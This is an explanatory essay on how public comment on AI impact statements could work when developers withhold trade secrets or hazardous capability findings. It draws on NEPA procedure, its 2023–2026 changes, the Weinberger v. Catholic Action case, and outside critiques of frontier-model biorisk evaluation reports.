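# Public comment on AI impact statements when model details are trade secrets or hazardous to publish

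## Impact statements, public comment and the two reasons to withhold

An impact statement forecasts the effects of a proposed action and its alternatives before anyone decides between them. The responsible body usually publishes a draft and opens a public comment period. Anyone may criticise the draft in writing, and the body must consider and answer the criticism. The US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) made this standard practice for federal projects such as roads, dams and pipelines, and other countries copied it. Since about 2017, scholars have proposed an equivalent for artificial intelligence. An AI impact statement would describe what a system is likely to do, and to whom, while there is still time to change or drop it.

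Applying the proposal to the most advanced models raises a problem that highways rarely do. Some of the information commenters would want is a trade secret of the company that built the model. They would also want to read findings about what the model can do, some of which would help a person who wanted to cause serious harm. A developer can have good reasons to withhold the trade secrets and the dangerous findings, but the draft may then contain too little for the public to criticise.

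### How a NEPA review runs

President Nixon signed NEPA on January 1, 1970. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)*, advocates thought that without a national policy, federal agencies were neither able nor inclined to consider the environment while pursuing their own missions. The act requires an agency to write a detailed statement before taking a "major" federal action that significantly affects the environment. The statement covers the action's foreseeable effects, any unavoidable harms, a reasonable range of alternatives (including doing nothing) and any irreversible commitment of federal resources. Granting a permit counts as a federal action, so a private company's power line can fall under NEPA.

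Most federal actions never get a full statement. As Munikoti, Nally and colleagues (2025), in *NEPATEC v2.0*, explain, agencies deal with the majority through categorical exclusions, meaning classes of action that normally have no significant effect. Where the significance is unknown, the agency writes a shorter environmental assessment, which either closes the matter or leads to a full statement. A full review followed regulations that the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), an advisory body in the White House, first issued in 1978. It went roughly like this:

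1. Scoping. The agency publishes a notice of intent in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette. It takes comments, usually for 30 days, on which alternatives and effects it ought to study.
2. The agency writes a draft statement and publishes it.
3. Public comment. Anyone may write in, and the 1978 rules told agencies to go looking for comments from people whom the project might interest or affect.
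4. The agency responds. It can correct a fact, add an alternative, redo part of the analysis, or explain why the comment changes nothing.
5. The agency publishes a final statement that includes its responses. If the project or its surroundings change considerably, it may have to write a supplement.
6. The agency signs a record of decision, which names the option it chose, the alternatives it analysed and any measures to reduce the damage.
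7. Opponents with a concrete stake may sue, typically on the ground that the agency failed to study something it should have. A judge can send the matter back.

The fourth step grew much larger. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert, 2023) describes a 1977 statement on an oil storage site in a Texas salt dome, in which the individual comments and replies take up fifteen pages. It also cites a 2020 statement that dealt with about 59,000 comments. According to the paper, agencies had to respond to every comment, relevant or not. This somewhat overstates the duty, because agencies had to respond only to substantive comments and could answer similar ones together.

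None of this obliges an agency to pick the less damaging option. NEPA requires study and disclosure, but in the Supreme Court's words it "does not mandate particular results". An agency can fully accept a critic's account of the harm, include it in the final statement, and still approve the project. The critic gets an answer on the record and sometimes a chance to sue. For projects under one federal permitting program for large infrastructure, the U.S. Code lets only parties that commented during the NEPA review sue over it. Someone must also have raised the issue in enough detail to put the agency on notice, unless the agency gave no reasonable opportunity to do so. That detail is hard to provide without seeing the relevant data.

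### What changed between 2023 and 2026

This is the procedure that AI proposals borrow, but it is no longer quite the one in force.

Congress amended NEPA in 2023. Every notice of intent must now include a request for public comment on alternatives, impacts and relevant studies, according to the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*. The first opportunity to comment is therefore required by statute, but the amendments do not require agencies to take comment on a draft. They cap a statement at 150 pages (300 for projects of extraordinary complexity), not counting citations and appendices, and give the agency two years to finish, which can be extended. Final statements that CEQ sampled from 2013 to 2018 averaged 661 pages, according to Munikoti and colleagues. A shorter document is easier for a lay reader, but the evidence that a technical critic needs will presumably move into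 the appendices. The amendments also let a project's sponsor write the statement, provided that the agency supervises the work, independently evaluates it and takes responsibility for it. An AI impact statement would probably need a similar arrangement, since the developer holds most of the facts.

The second change removed the draft as a general requirement. On January 20, 2025, President Trump revoked the 1977 order in which President Carter had directed CEQ to write regulations for all agencies. CEQ concluded that it had no authority to keep the regulations without the order, and its rescission took effect that April. The regulations had required agencies to publish a draft, seek comment and respond. *Decoding Agencies' New NEPA Procedures* (Martin and Perls, 2025) compares the earlier versions, all of which contained this requirement, with the template that CEQ circulated to agencies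 in April 2025. Under the template, publishing a draft is optional, and an agency preparing a full statement must seek comment only at the notice of intent, before there is any analysis to criticise.

The template is not binding, and agencies may offer more. When commenters warned that public participation would shrink, CEQ called the harm speculative, because agencies could keep following their existing procedures. CEQ was right about the law, but the commenters' fear looks better founded than it acknowledged. The Departments of Energy, Defense and the Interior adopted procedures close to the template within three months, and CEQ's chairman later advised agencies to put efficiency and certainty ahead of any other policy objective (Scarlett (2025), in *Implementation of the National Environmental Policy Act*).

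CEQ did take comments on the rescission itself. In the final rule, *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026), it counted about 108,385 submissions, of which some 90,000 were campaign form letters and about 457 were unique. CEQ replied to them by theme and changed nothing, saying it had no discretion to decide otherwise. This was rulemaking, not an environmental review, but it illustrates how little comments can do once the body receiving them regards the decision as made.

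The third change came from the Supreme Court. In Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, a federal board had approved a railway out of Utah's Uinta Basin, and an appeals court had faulted it for not studying the effects of projects upstream and downstream of the line, in practice oil drilling and refining. The justices reversed that ruling 8–0 on May 29, 2025. They held that courts owe agencies substantial deference in NEPA cases and that the board did not have to consider projects separate in time or place from the railway, according to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*. Justice Kavanaugh called NEPA "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock", as quoted in E&E News' *Supreme Court sets tighter limits on NEPA reviews*. Even a proven violation need not suspend the approval while the agency redoes its work, according to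 the law firm Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*.

An agency that gives a thin answer to a commenter's good criticism now runs less risk in court. The ruling on scope would matter even more for an AI impact statement that followed the same pattern, because nearly all the effects of a released model come from what other people do with it. It is unclear whether a user's misuse would count as a separate project or as an effect of the release. Martin and Perls note that the Court left room to consider a project's own effects even when they occur later or elsewhere.

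### The idea moves to algorithms

The legal scholar Andrew Selbst proposed "algorithmic impact statements," modeled on environmental impact statements, in a 2017 article on predictive policing, *Disparate Impact in Big Data Policing*. Before choosing software to forecast crime, a police department would have to evaluate how well the available options worked and how much each might discriminate, and let the public comment.

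The AI Now Institute, a research centre then at New York University, turned the idea into a general framework the next year. Dillon Reisman, Jason Schultz, Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker wrote it for public agencies that buy or build automated decision systems. An agency would assess its own system, let outside researchers examine it, and tell the public about it before acquiring it. It would then ask for comments, and people affected by the system could challenge a poor assessment or a harmful use.

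Both proposals assume that a public body is about to make a decision, which is not the case for most advanced models. A private company decides to release the model and needs no federal permit, so there is no agency to receive comments and no record of decision to challenge. In *A relationship and not a thing*, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2022) describe accountability as a relation between an actor (here the developer), a forum that can question and judge the actor (a regulator), and a public that can hold the forum to account, usually through the courts. Without the public, they argue, the regulator's standards drift toward the developer's priorities. They also point out that the developer has to do most of the documenting and therefore chooses what to include, that trade secret protection prevents outsiders from checking, and that liability for known dangers gives a company some reason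 not to find out about them.

Mehta and colleagues identify a further weakness in existing AI documentation by comparing it with environmental statements. A model card, a short sheet reporting one model's measured performance, gives detail about a component but little about its effects in use. The government assessments they examined in Canada and China do the reverse. The Canadian form relies on yes/no questions with no room to elaborate. They also cite two researchers who concluded that someone who knew nothing about the algorithm could have guessed the contents of a partly public Chinese filing on the "hot search" ranking of the platform Weibo. These are only a handful of documents, but they show that a published assessment can contain too little to comment on even when nothing has been redacted.

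For advanced models, three kinds of document come closest to an impact statement. A developer publishes a system card with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. A safety framework is the developer's standing account of how it assesses and limits severe risks. A risk report gives a reasoned estimate of how much danger remains with the safeguards in place, for a given model or date. Together they cover much of what a draft statement would contain, but not a serious comparison of alternatives such as releasing later or not at all.

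None of them usually includes a formal comment step. A system card typically comes out on the day of release, after the developer has already decided to release the model. Critics do respond, often in detail, but the developer doesn't have to read their comments by a set date, reply to them, or publish a final version that includes its answers. Some US states now require frontier developers (companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, as defined by thresholds in each law) to publish some of this material, but no US law appears to require a statement in the full NEPA form.

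### Trade secrets and information hazards

A trade secret is information that has value because competitors lack it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. For an AI model, trade secrets could include the mix of training data, the training settings and the internal design.

An information hazard, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in 2011, is a risk that arises from the spread of true information. The kind relevant here comes from publishing capability findings, which are results about what a model can do, when they could help someone cause serious harm. One example of a capability finding is the result of a test of whether novices with access to a model get further on a dangerous laboratory task than novices without it. A log showing which of the model's answers got the novices past which obstacle is also a capability finding, and is much more hazardous.

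The two reasons to withhold differ mainly in who a leak harms. If the training recipe leaks, its owner loses money but can sue whoever took it, and a court can estimate the loss and award damages that make up for much of it. If the laboratory log leaks, the harm falls on third parties who had no say in the matter, while the developer may lose very little. Secrecy cannot be restored in either case, but no remedy comparable to damages exists once a hazardous method reaches someone willing to use it. The owner of a trade secret may also waive it, sell it, or share it under contract, whereas nobody can accept a hazard on behalf of the people it might harm.

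The two reasons also call for excluding different people. A trade secret is safe with almost anyone who does not compete with the owner, so a toxicologist or a town council could read it with little harm. A hazardous finding has to be kept from would-be attackers, who are much harder to identify among commenters. Some passages are covered by both reasons, such as a description of a model's safeguards that may be worth money to a rival and useful to someone trying to get around them. If the developer cites only one reason, the precautions may not address the other.

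The developer also has a motive to stretch either claim, because a reader who cannot see a withheld result cannot tell whether it is secret, dangerous or just embarrassing. The form of withholding therefore matters. Redaction removes passages from an otherwise public document. A confidential annex puts the material in a separate part that officials receive and the public does not. Restricted-access review lets selected outsiders examine the material under conditions of secrecy. An external reviewer, independent of the developer, reads the material and reports publicly on what it supports. NEPA reviews have long had to deal with withheld material too, since the public gets a statement only as far as the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) allows, and FOIA opens federal records subject to listed exemptions.

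## What public comment contributes and what commenters need to see

The harm a redaction does depends on what the comment period is supposed to achieve. Public comment serves several purposes in an environmental review, and commenters need a different part of the document for each. A resident can object to a road after reading one paragraph about it, but a reviewer needs the underlying numbers to find a mistake in a traffic forecast.

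### Five uses of a comment, and the text each one needs

Correcting errors requires the most detail. To show that a traffic forecast is too low, a commenter needs the vehicle counts, the assumed growth rate and the calculation that turns them into a forecast. For an AI model, the equivalents are the number of test questions, a few typical questions, the scores, how the developer prompted the model, and the score that would have led to a different conclusion. If the developer publishes only its conclusion that the model gave no significant help, a commenter who disagrees has no way to correct it.

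Some comments supply facts that the statement's preparers lacked. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Ways to get involved* describes scoping as a chance for tribes and the public to supply information, point out foreseeable effects and suggest alternatives. A farmer who knows that a field floods every spring needs only a map of the proposed route to comment usefully. A school could likewise comment on a model if it knew the intended uses, safeguards and release date. A virologist would need the developer's threat model, its account of who might misuse the model, with what skills and money, and at which step the model might help them. She could then point out that the tests skip the step where beginners usually fail.

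To propose an alternative, a commenter has to know what the project is for, which options the agency considered and why it rejected them. For a model, the options might include a later release, access for vetted customers only, or keeping the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) private. Little of this is hazardous to publish, although a launch date may be commercially sensitive. The usual obstacle is that developers don't write a comparison of their options.

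Comments also build a record for courts. A commenter who may later sue has to be able to cite particular passages. To challenge the secrecy itself, she also needs to know where passages are missing and the reason the agency gave. A list of redactions with reasons would give her this information without revealing the contents. For AI models, comments would serve this purpose only where a law created a decision that people could challenge in court.

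The last purpose of public comment is to give affected people a say. They need a plain description of the project, who bears the risk, and when the decision will be made. People can reasonably refuse a risk they cannot calculate, so redaction barely affects this kind of comment. Agencies can also acknowledge it and set it aside more easily than any other kind.

### Whether comments change decisions

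The most direct measurement for NEPA comes from Stava, Thogmartin and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the substantive influence of public comment*. They examined 108 impact statements spanning 22 years, looking for changes that the agency credited to public comments:

- Agencies modified the alternatives in 78 statements and credited comments in 69 of them.
- They modified the plans for reducing damage in 45 statements and credited comments every time.
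- They switched to a new preferred alternative in 21 of 104 statements, again always crediting comments. (The abstract elsewhere puts this at 11%, which does not match 21 of 104, or about 20%.)

The researchers concluded that comments led to substantive changes in the decision in 62% of cases, a high share for a process that critics describe as unlikely to change outcomes.

There are a few reasons not to take the 62% at face value. The measure relies on what agencies wrote, and agencies have a motive to credit the public because it makes the review look effective. Some agencies may have wanted the change already. The study has no comparison group of similar projects without comments. It also counts statements rather than letters, so a review with 50,000 ignored comments and one influential one counts as a success. I still expect the true effect to be well above zero, because agencies that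 made changes could have given other reasons, and for nine of the 78 statements with modified alternatives they did not credit comments.

The figures are also for a procedure that agencies no longer have to follow. Xuereb's *The Price of Speed* (2026) calls the period that began in 2025 the most consequential retrenchment in NEPA's 55-year history. If agencies take comments only at the notice of intent, those comments might still bring in new alternatives, but not corrections.

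Studies of rulemaking, the process by which agencies write regulations, are less encouraging. *Lost in the Flood*, by Balla, Beck and colleagues, examined mass comment campaigns, in which an advocacy group gets its supporters to send similar letters. It covered about 1,000 campaigns aimed at 21 rules that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed between 2012 and 2016, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Are Agencies Responsive To Mass Comment Campaigns?*. The EPA usually responded in procedural terms, but the campaigns did not bring substantive changes to the rules. The researchers caution that they cannot tell from their data whether the campaigns had any direct influence.

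The Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?* finds that agencies writing rules with large economic effects made a change on 42% of the issues commenters raised. Agencies granted more than half of the requests to clarify wording but a much smaller share of the requests to change substance. Objections to a rule's legal basis received the longest answers but rarely changed the policy.

These results are compatible with Stava's. A specific comment that an agency can act on sometimes changes a decision, but more copies of the same letter do little. For an AI impact statement, the number of comments received would therefore be a poor measure of success. Redaction would also do the most harm to the comments most likely to affect a decision, because they depend on detail.

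Large numbers of comments also burden agencies. Raab, Nally and colleagues (2025), in *Audit, Alignment, and Optimization of LM-Powered Subroutines*, describe comment processing under NEPA as tedious expert work that delays projects. They report that the number of comments is rising and that commenters now use generative AI. They built a tool that uses language models to sort and summarise comments, with experts checking the output. Agencies may come to need such software, because a campaign can now word every letter differently, and agencies can no longer spot the duplicates by matching text.

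Mehta and colleagues report an older criticism that impact statements came to justify projects instead of holding their planners to account. Even an excellent comment on a draft statement comes late if the agency has already settled on a design. Critics of AI models usually start even later, after the model's release.

### What outsiders found in AI safety documents

Outsiders have critiqued the public text even without a comment period, and their critiques show what a careful reader can learn from it.

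In September 2024 OpenAI released its o1-preview model. The system card gave the model a "medium" rating for the risk that it would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, meaning that it could help experts but not novices. Under its own policy, OpenAI would have had to add safeguards before releasing a model rated "high". OpenAI said the model could not replace the laboratory skills that novices lack, and it supported this with three multiple-choice tests.

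Luca Righetti (2024), in *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, asked whether those tests could bear the conclusion. Righetti then worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that had funded two of the three. His reasoning was that a test can rule out a dangerous ability only if it is clearly easier than the real task and the model clearly fails it. He then compared the model's scores with those of human experts:

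| Test | o1-preview | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA (finding errors in laboratory protocols) | 74.5% for a near-final version, 81% for the final one | About 79%, with internet access |
| Gryphon tacit knowledge (practical details that papers leave out) | 69.1% for a near-final version, final score not published | Not published |
| Cloning Scenarios (planning how to copy and combine DNA) | 39.4% for a near-final version | 60%, with specialist software |

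OpenAI had not reported the expert score for ProtocolQA. Righetti could supply it because the test was public and its creators had measured expert performance. The model had roughly matched the experts, so the test did not support the claim that the model couldn't help a novice.

He couldn't judge how hard the Gryphon test was, because neither OpenAI nor Gryphon Scientific, which developed the questions, had shared an example. Without an expert score, he also couldn't tell whether o1-preview's 69% was a failure or as good as any human would do. He could still check one claim against OpenAI's own chart. OpenAI wrote that o1-preview had "non-trivially" outperformed its predecessor GPT-4o, but the scores were 69% and 66.7%.

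Cloning Scenarios was the only test on which the model scored clearly below the experts. Righetti doubted its relevance, because the test measures help for professional research and some weapons need no cloning. He also noticed that four of the five scores OpenAI listed were 39.4%, on a set of 41 questions. A single run through 41 questions cannot produce that score, because 16 correct answers make 39.0% and 17 make 41.5%. OpenAI may have averaged several runs or used fewer questions, but this is unclear from the published text.

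None of this shows that o1-preview was dangerous. Righetti concluded that he couldn't tell whether the model met OpenAI's definition of high risk, and that he didn't know whether OpenAI could either. He also credited OpenAI with publishing enough to criticise, and noted that other companies published much less.

Righetti's post drew a comment that shows the value of expert knowledge. The creator of BioLP-bench, a similar test, wrote that models could score about the same on ProtocolQA and very differently on his own test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 48% on ProtocolQA and 7.1% on BioLP-bench, while GPT-4o scored 53% and 17%. He took this to mean that the tests may not measure what their creators think they do. Righetti replied that he would worry more if a model matched the experts on one test but not on the other. A comment period is meant to produce this kind of exchange, but this one took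 place after the release, and nobody at OpenAI had to answer it.

In December 2024 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, that most of the tests in the card for the full o1 model had used other versions. He sent OpenAI a draft and asked which parts did apply to the released model, and two days later he had received no substantive reply. Two days is short notice, but the old NEPA rules would have required an agency to answer eventually.

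In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed eight developers for the research organisation Epoch AI. They could interpret the results of publicly described benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with automatic grading) because they could read example questions and compare scores across models. A high score was still ambiguous, since answering questions about laboratory work is not the same as doing it. They could say little about most of the other evaluations. For four of the eight developers, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek, Ho and Berg found nothing the company had released that showed whether it ran biological risk evaluations at all.

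Ho and Berg's clearest example is a trial in which Anthropic measured "uplift", or how much better people plan the acquisition of a biological weapon with its model Claude Opus 4 than with the internet alone. The internet-only group scored 25%, and Anthropic's threshold for significant additional risk was a fivefold improvement, which would be a score of 125%. Ho and Berg couldn't tell whether a score above 100% was possible, because Anthropic had published neither the scoring rubric nor the range of scores. They accepted that a rubric might be hazardous to publish, but the range of scores is unlikely to help an attacker.

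Despite all this, they thought Anthropic was largely justified in applying stricter safeguards to the model. Anthropic had claimed only that it could not rule out the danger, and thin evidence was enough to support that. OpenAI's claim that o1-preview could *not* help novices needed much better evidence.

Vague wording can also leave readers uninformed when nothing is secret. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The best score was 34% and the median was 18%. Phrases such as "may consider" made it hard to predict what a company would do or to check later whether it had kept a commitment. A low score does not prove poor practice, because a company may do more than it writes down. But removing redactions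 would not help commenters assess a sentence that makes no commitment.

### The STREAM reporting standard

Several of these complaints concern details that a developer could supply in a sentence or two. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, turned them into a checklist of 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. Righetti is one of the authors, and 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society commented on it. For each test, a developer should publish:

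- the threat it relates to, and which scores would count as evidence that a dangerous ability is present or absent;
- an example question with an answer, the number of questions and the method of grading;
- the exact version of the model, the safeguards that were active, and the techniques used to get the best performance out of it (known as elicitation);
- the scores with their uncertainty, and a human or other comparison.

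The developer should also explain how the results support its overall conclusion, what results would have overturned it, and whether anyone notable disagreed. All of this has to appear in the model report itself. An expert score that appears only in the benchmark's original paper does not count, so readers would not have to search for it as Righetti did.

STREAM does not require developers to publish hazardous or proprietary information, and it offers two alternatives to full disclosure. A developer can redact most of an example question, provided that readers can still see how complex the task is. The sample text by McCaslin and colleagues omits the pathogen's name, the gene's name and the laboratory steps, but it shows the form of the question, the approximate length of each missing passage, and a note that the question is of about average difficulty for the test. For other details, the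 developer can give the material to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and print that party's statement about it in the report. The developer then loses no marks for the omission.

I think the redacted example is better than an independent party's statement, because readers can still form their own view. The statement replaces their judgement with that party's, and its value depends on how much the party saw and how freely it could write.

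Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM checklist to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which predate STREAM. Of the 23 criteria compared, 16 were each met partly or fully by at least one report, and no report met the other seven. The missing items included example questions, full details of elicitation and the results that would have changed the conclusion. All three graders had helped to write STREAM, but they sent their assessments to the companies for objections before finalising them.

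Gaps like these can change what a reader concludes. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other papers, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and came close on the rest (one of those expert scores came from a harder version of the test). On a virology test, OpenAI reported 59% for both o3 and the older o1, which suggested no progress. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran the harder version it recommends and got 44% for o3 and 35% for o1. SecureBio needed access to the models to do this, but someone commenting on a draft before release would have only the text.

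STREAM covers one method of testing in one area of risk. It grades only the reporting, so a developer could satisfy every criterion while describing a bad test. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) warns policymakers against mandating assessments that lack theoretical validity or rigorous methods. Better reporting does not remove that problem, but it lets outsiders see it.

### The competent-reader test

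The critiques suggest a test for any public version of an impact statement. A reader with the relevant training and enough time, but no private access, should be able to tell whether the conclusion follows from the evidence.

A disclosure can pass the "does it follow?" test even when the answer is no. ProtocolQA passes because Righetti could say that the result did not support OpenAI's conclusion. The Gryphon result fails because he couldn't say either way. The number of redacted words is therefore a poor guide, since a developer could remove pages of laboratory procedure and still pass, or remove one expert score and fail.

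A developer that fails can either publish more or claim less. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version of claiming less for papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Researchers with evidence too dangerous to publish could show it to a confidential panel and publish a summary, which would support a strong but qualified claim. If they couldn't show it even to the panel, they could still mention it, but not use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or safe to release. The same rule would suit an impact statement, although a company has a stronger incentive than a researcher to make the claim anyway.

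The test assumes that the published evidence is true. McCaslin and colleagues mention Volkswagen, which manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars. A competent reader of the company's figures would have agreed that the conclusion followed from them. Catching the fraud required access to the cars. For an AI model, the nearest equivalent is letting an external reviewer see the withheld material and rerun some of the tests.

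## How environmental law handles secret information

NEPA has no secrecy rules of its own. Congress required each agency to give its impact statement to the President, CEQ and the public "as provided by section 552 of title 5", which is FOIA. That phrase remains in GovInfo's text of the amended act. An agency that wants to withhold part of a statement from the public therefore has to find a FOIA exemption that covers it.

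FOIA has nine exemptions. Exemption 1 covers information that officials have properly classified in the interest of national defence or foreign policy. Exemption 3 covers information that another statute keeps secret, and Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. When only part of a record is exempt, the agency must release any non-exempt part it can reasonably separate.

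Congress may have cited FOIA to strengthen NEPA's duty to publish rather than to restrict it, since FOIA exists to open government records. In *The Application of NEPA to Nuclear Weapons Production, Storage, and Testing*, Sauber (1984) thought an advocate could argue this persuasively. The Supreme Court chose the restrictive reading in a case about nuclear weapons in Hawaii.

### Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii

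In 1975 the Navy planned to move ammunition from other parts of Oahu to its West Loch depot, where it would build 48 earth-covered magazines. The depot lay a mile from the final approach to a major runway at Honolulu's international airport. The Navy wrote a short environmental assessment that dealt only with conventional weapons. It found no significant impact beyond that of the weapons already there, so the Navy did not prepare a full environmental impact statement. The Navy later agreed in court that the new magazines could hold nuclear weapons, but its regulations forbade it to say whether they did.

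Local environmental and peace groups sued in March 1978. They wanted a full statement covering the risk of a nuclear accident, the extra danger from nearby aircraft, the effects of an accident on the people of Hawaii, and low-level radiation from the stored weapons. The Navy wrote a general study of nuclear weapons storage that year, which concluded that storage posed no hazard. It did not refer to any particular site or discuss sabotage or a plane crash. The trial court dismissed the case because it thought the Navy had complied with NEPA as far as secrecy allowed.

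The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, disagreed in *Catholic Action of Hawaii/Peace Education Project v. Brown* (1980). The judges accepted that the Navy could not reveal whether it would store nuclear weapons at West Loch. But the public already knew that the depot could hold them, so analyzing the effects of storing them there would reveal nothing secret. The Navy could write a "hypothetical" statement that considered a range of assumed stockpiles without confirming any of them, and send the actual numbers and types privately to the Secretary of the Navy. The judges also wanted voters to be able to judge such decisions, because voters, unlike courts, need not hesitate to overrule an informed official, and an agency that could conceal an unpopular decision would escape their judgement.

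All nine justices voted to reverse in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii* (1981). Justice Rehnquist, writing for seven of them, gave two reasons:

- FOIA governs what an agency must publish under NEPA, and Exemption 1 protects classified information about nuclear weapons storage. If the Navy could withhold a real statement, a court could not make it write a hypothetical one for publication. FOIA does not oblige agencies to create documents.
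- An agency owes a statement only when it proposes an action. Building a depot that could hold nuclear weapons was not a proposal to store them there. The Navy could neither confirm nor deny such a proposal, so nobody could establish that it owed a statement.

Rehnquist concluded that the Navy's compliance with NEPA was "beyond judicial scrutiny" in this case.

Sauber's objection to the second reason is a good one. An earlier ruling had distinguished proposals from ideas to spare agencies from studying plans they might drop, but the Navy had already built the magazines. Under the later ruling, it could fill them with warheads and no court could know that the storage was more than an idea. A federal court in California followed the later ruling in 1982, when neighbours of a naval weapons station at Seal Beach asked for an impact statement and could not prove that a proposal existed.

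McChesney (1982), in *Nuclear Weapons and "Secret" Impact Statements*, thought the case was correctly decided and expected few others like it. Most large military projects show up in budgets, in public controversy or on the ground, so the government can't plausibly refuse to admit that they exist. But McChesney regretted the ruling's possible effect on hypothetical statements, which analyse assumed cases. Every impact statement is partly hypothetical, and analysing assumed cases may be better than cutting every passage that touches a secret. The Court stopped judges from ordering hypothetical statements, but agencies can still write them.

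An AI developer could also write a hypothetical statement describing what would follow if its model gave novices substantial help with a biological weapon, and which safeguards the developer would then apply, without publishing the test result. Commenters could criticise the scenario and the safeguards, but they couldn't tell whether the developer had reached the right conclusion about its own model. The statement would therefore fail the competent-reader test on the question that matters most.

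Justice Blackmun, joined by Justice Brennan, agreed with the U.S. Supreme Court's outcome but thought the majority had understated the Navy's duties to prepare environmental impact statements and release what it can. He wrote in a concurrence that the Navy must prepare a statement for any major action with a significant environmental effect, classified or not. It need not publish the statement if the contents, or even the fact that the statement exists, would reveal properly classified material, but it must release any unclassified information that it can separate and that no other rule protects. Blackmun thought Exemption 1 was enough to decide the case without putting the Navy's compliance beyond the reach of judges.

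### The duty to study and the duty to publish

The majority and the concurrence agreed that NEPA aims to improve agency decisions and inform the public, and that an agency may have to pursue the first goal even when it cannot pursue the second. Rehnquist wrote that the Navy "must consider environmental consequences in its decisionmaking process" even if Exemption 1 kept the results secret. He was less clear about whether the Navy had to prepare a full internal statement, saying only that Defense Department regulations could fairly be read to require one. McChesney concluded that NEPA itself probably requires one. Sauber concluded that, in effect, an agency needs no statement when it may conceal the whole project.

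An outsider could hardly enforce the duty under either reading. To sue, she would have to show that the agency had proposed something, which it may refuse to confirm, and that the study was missing or inadequate, which is difficult without reading it. Rehnquist also relied on a nineteenth-century precedent against holding trials that would inevitably disclose confidential matters.

Judges can do more when the project itself is public. In 1971 the Atomic Energy Commission planned Project Cannikin, the explosion of a five-megaton nuclear warhead beneath Amchitka Island, off Alaska. The commission's published final impact statement did not mention secret government studies that cast doubt on the test's safety. Environmental groups learned of the studies and asked for them, along with comments by CEQ and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). According to McChesney, the federal appeals court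 in Washington held that the commission couldn't exclude information just by calling it confidential. The statement had to include responsible scientific opinion against the test unless a statute exempted that opinion. The trial judge inspected the disputed documents privately and ordered the commission to release some of them.

Sauber writes that the released studies indicated a more severe environmental threat than the commission's statement had. The appeals court had serious doubts about the statement but would not override the President's judgement that national security required the explosion. The Supreme Court met in a special Saturday session on November 6, 1971, and refused to intervene, and the commission detonated the warhead that day.

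In a 1973 case that also arose from Cannikin, the Supreme Court ruled that judges could not examine classified documents to pick out the harmless parts. Congress amended Exemption 1 the next year to cover only information that is "in fact properly classified", and a "top secret" label alone no longer prevents a judge from examining a document.

When a judge inspects a study privately, no opposing expert can point out a missing scenario or an implausible assumption, and after the Seven County ruling she must also give the agency substantial deference. She can probably judge whether officials have overstated a secrecy claim more reliably than whether they have done the science well.

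Secrecy also weakens critics inside the agency. McChesney points out that staff who want environmental harm taken seriously rely on outside pressure when they argue with the offices that run the projects. If nobody outside reads the study, they lose their strongest allies. Safety staff at an AI developer would presumably face the same problem if a risk assessment stayed inside the company.

### The classified-annex rule

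For more than forty years, CEQ's NEPA regulations let agencies restrict statements about classified proposals under their own security rules. They also let agencies put the classified portions in annexes so that the rest could be published. The Defense Department's version required such annexes whenever feasible.

An annex is better for readers than a redacted document because the writer has to decide early which facts are secret and produce a main text that makes sense without them. Redaction removes whatever is secret from a finished statement, even a number on which a conclusion depends. However, neither version of the rule required the public text to summarise the annex.

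CEQ removed the general rule along with the rest of its regulations. FOIA still requires agencies to release separable material, but the public may now have to request a document that an agency would previously have designed for publication.

The Defense Department kept the annex rule. The procedures that the Department of Defense (2025) adopted on June 30, 2025 require officials to put classified portions in appendices "to the extent practicable" so that the public can read the rest. The procedures also settle, for this department, the question that Rehnquist avoided. A classified statement must meet the same content requirements as a published one, and the decision-maker must consider it, but the public can't review it or comment on it.

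The form of the rule has changed, though. The Navy used to have its own published regulations, including the passage Blackmun quoted in 1981. The Department of the Navy (2025) withdrew them because they implemented CEQ regulations that no longer existed, and procedures for the whole Defense Department replaced them. According to FR Tracker (2025), the withdrawal took effect on July 3, 2025, a month before the comment period on it closed. The new procedures expressly do not govern the rights of anyone outside the federal government. They also apply to many reviews that began under the old rules, because a memorandum by Marks (2026) lets Defense officials finish under the earlier procedures only if they have published the final document or are about to.

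The Energy Department, which is responsible for producing nuclear weapons, went further. Its *National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) Implementing Procedures* (2025) are guidance rather than regulation. They confer no legal rights, and the department may depart from them case by case, so any promise in them about secret material would give an outsider little to rely on in court. Transportation, Agriculture, Commerce and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission also changed their rules on July 3, 2025, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Agencies Significantly Narrowed NEPA Requirements, Changes Effective Immediately*. Losing the general annex rule probably matters less to them, because a highway or a forest plan is rarely classified.

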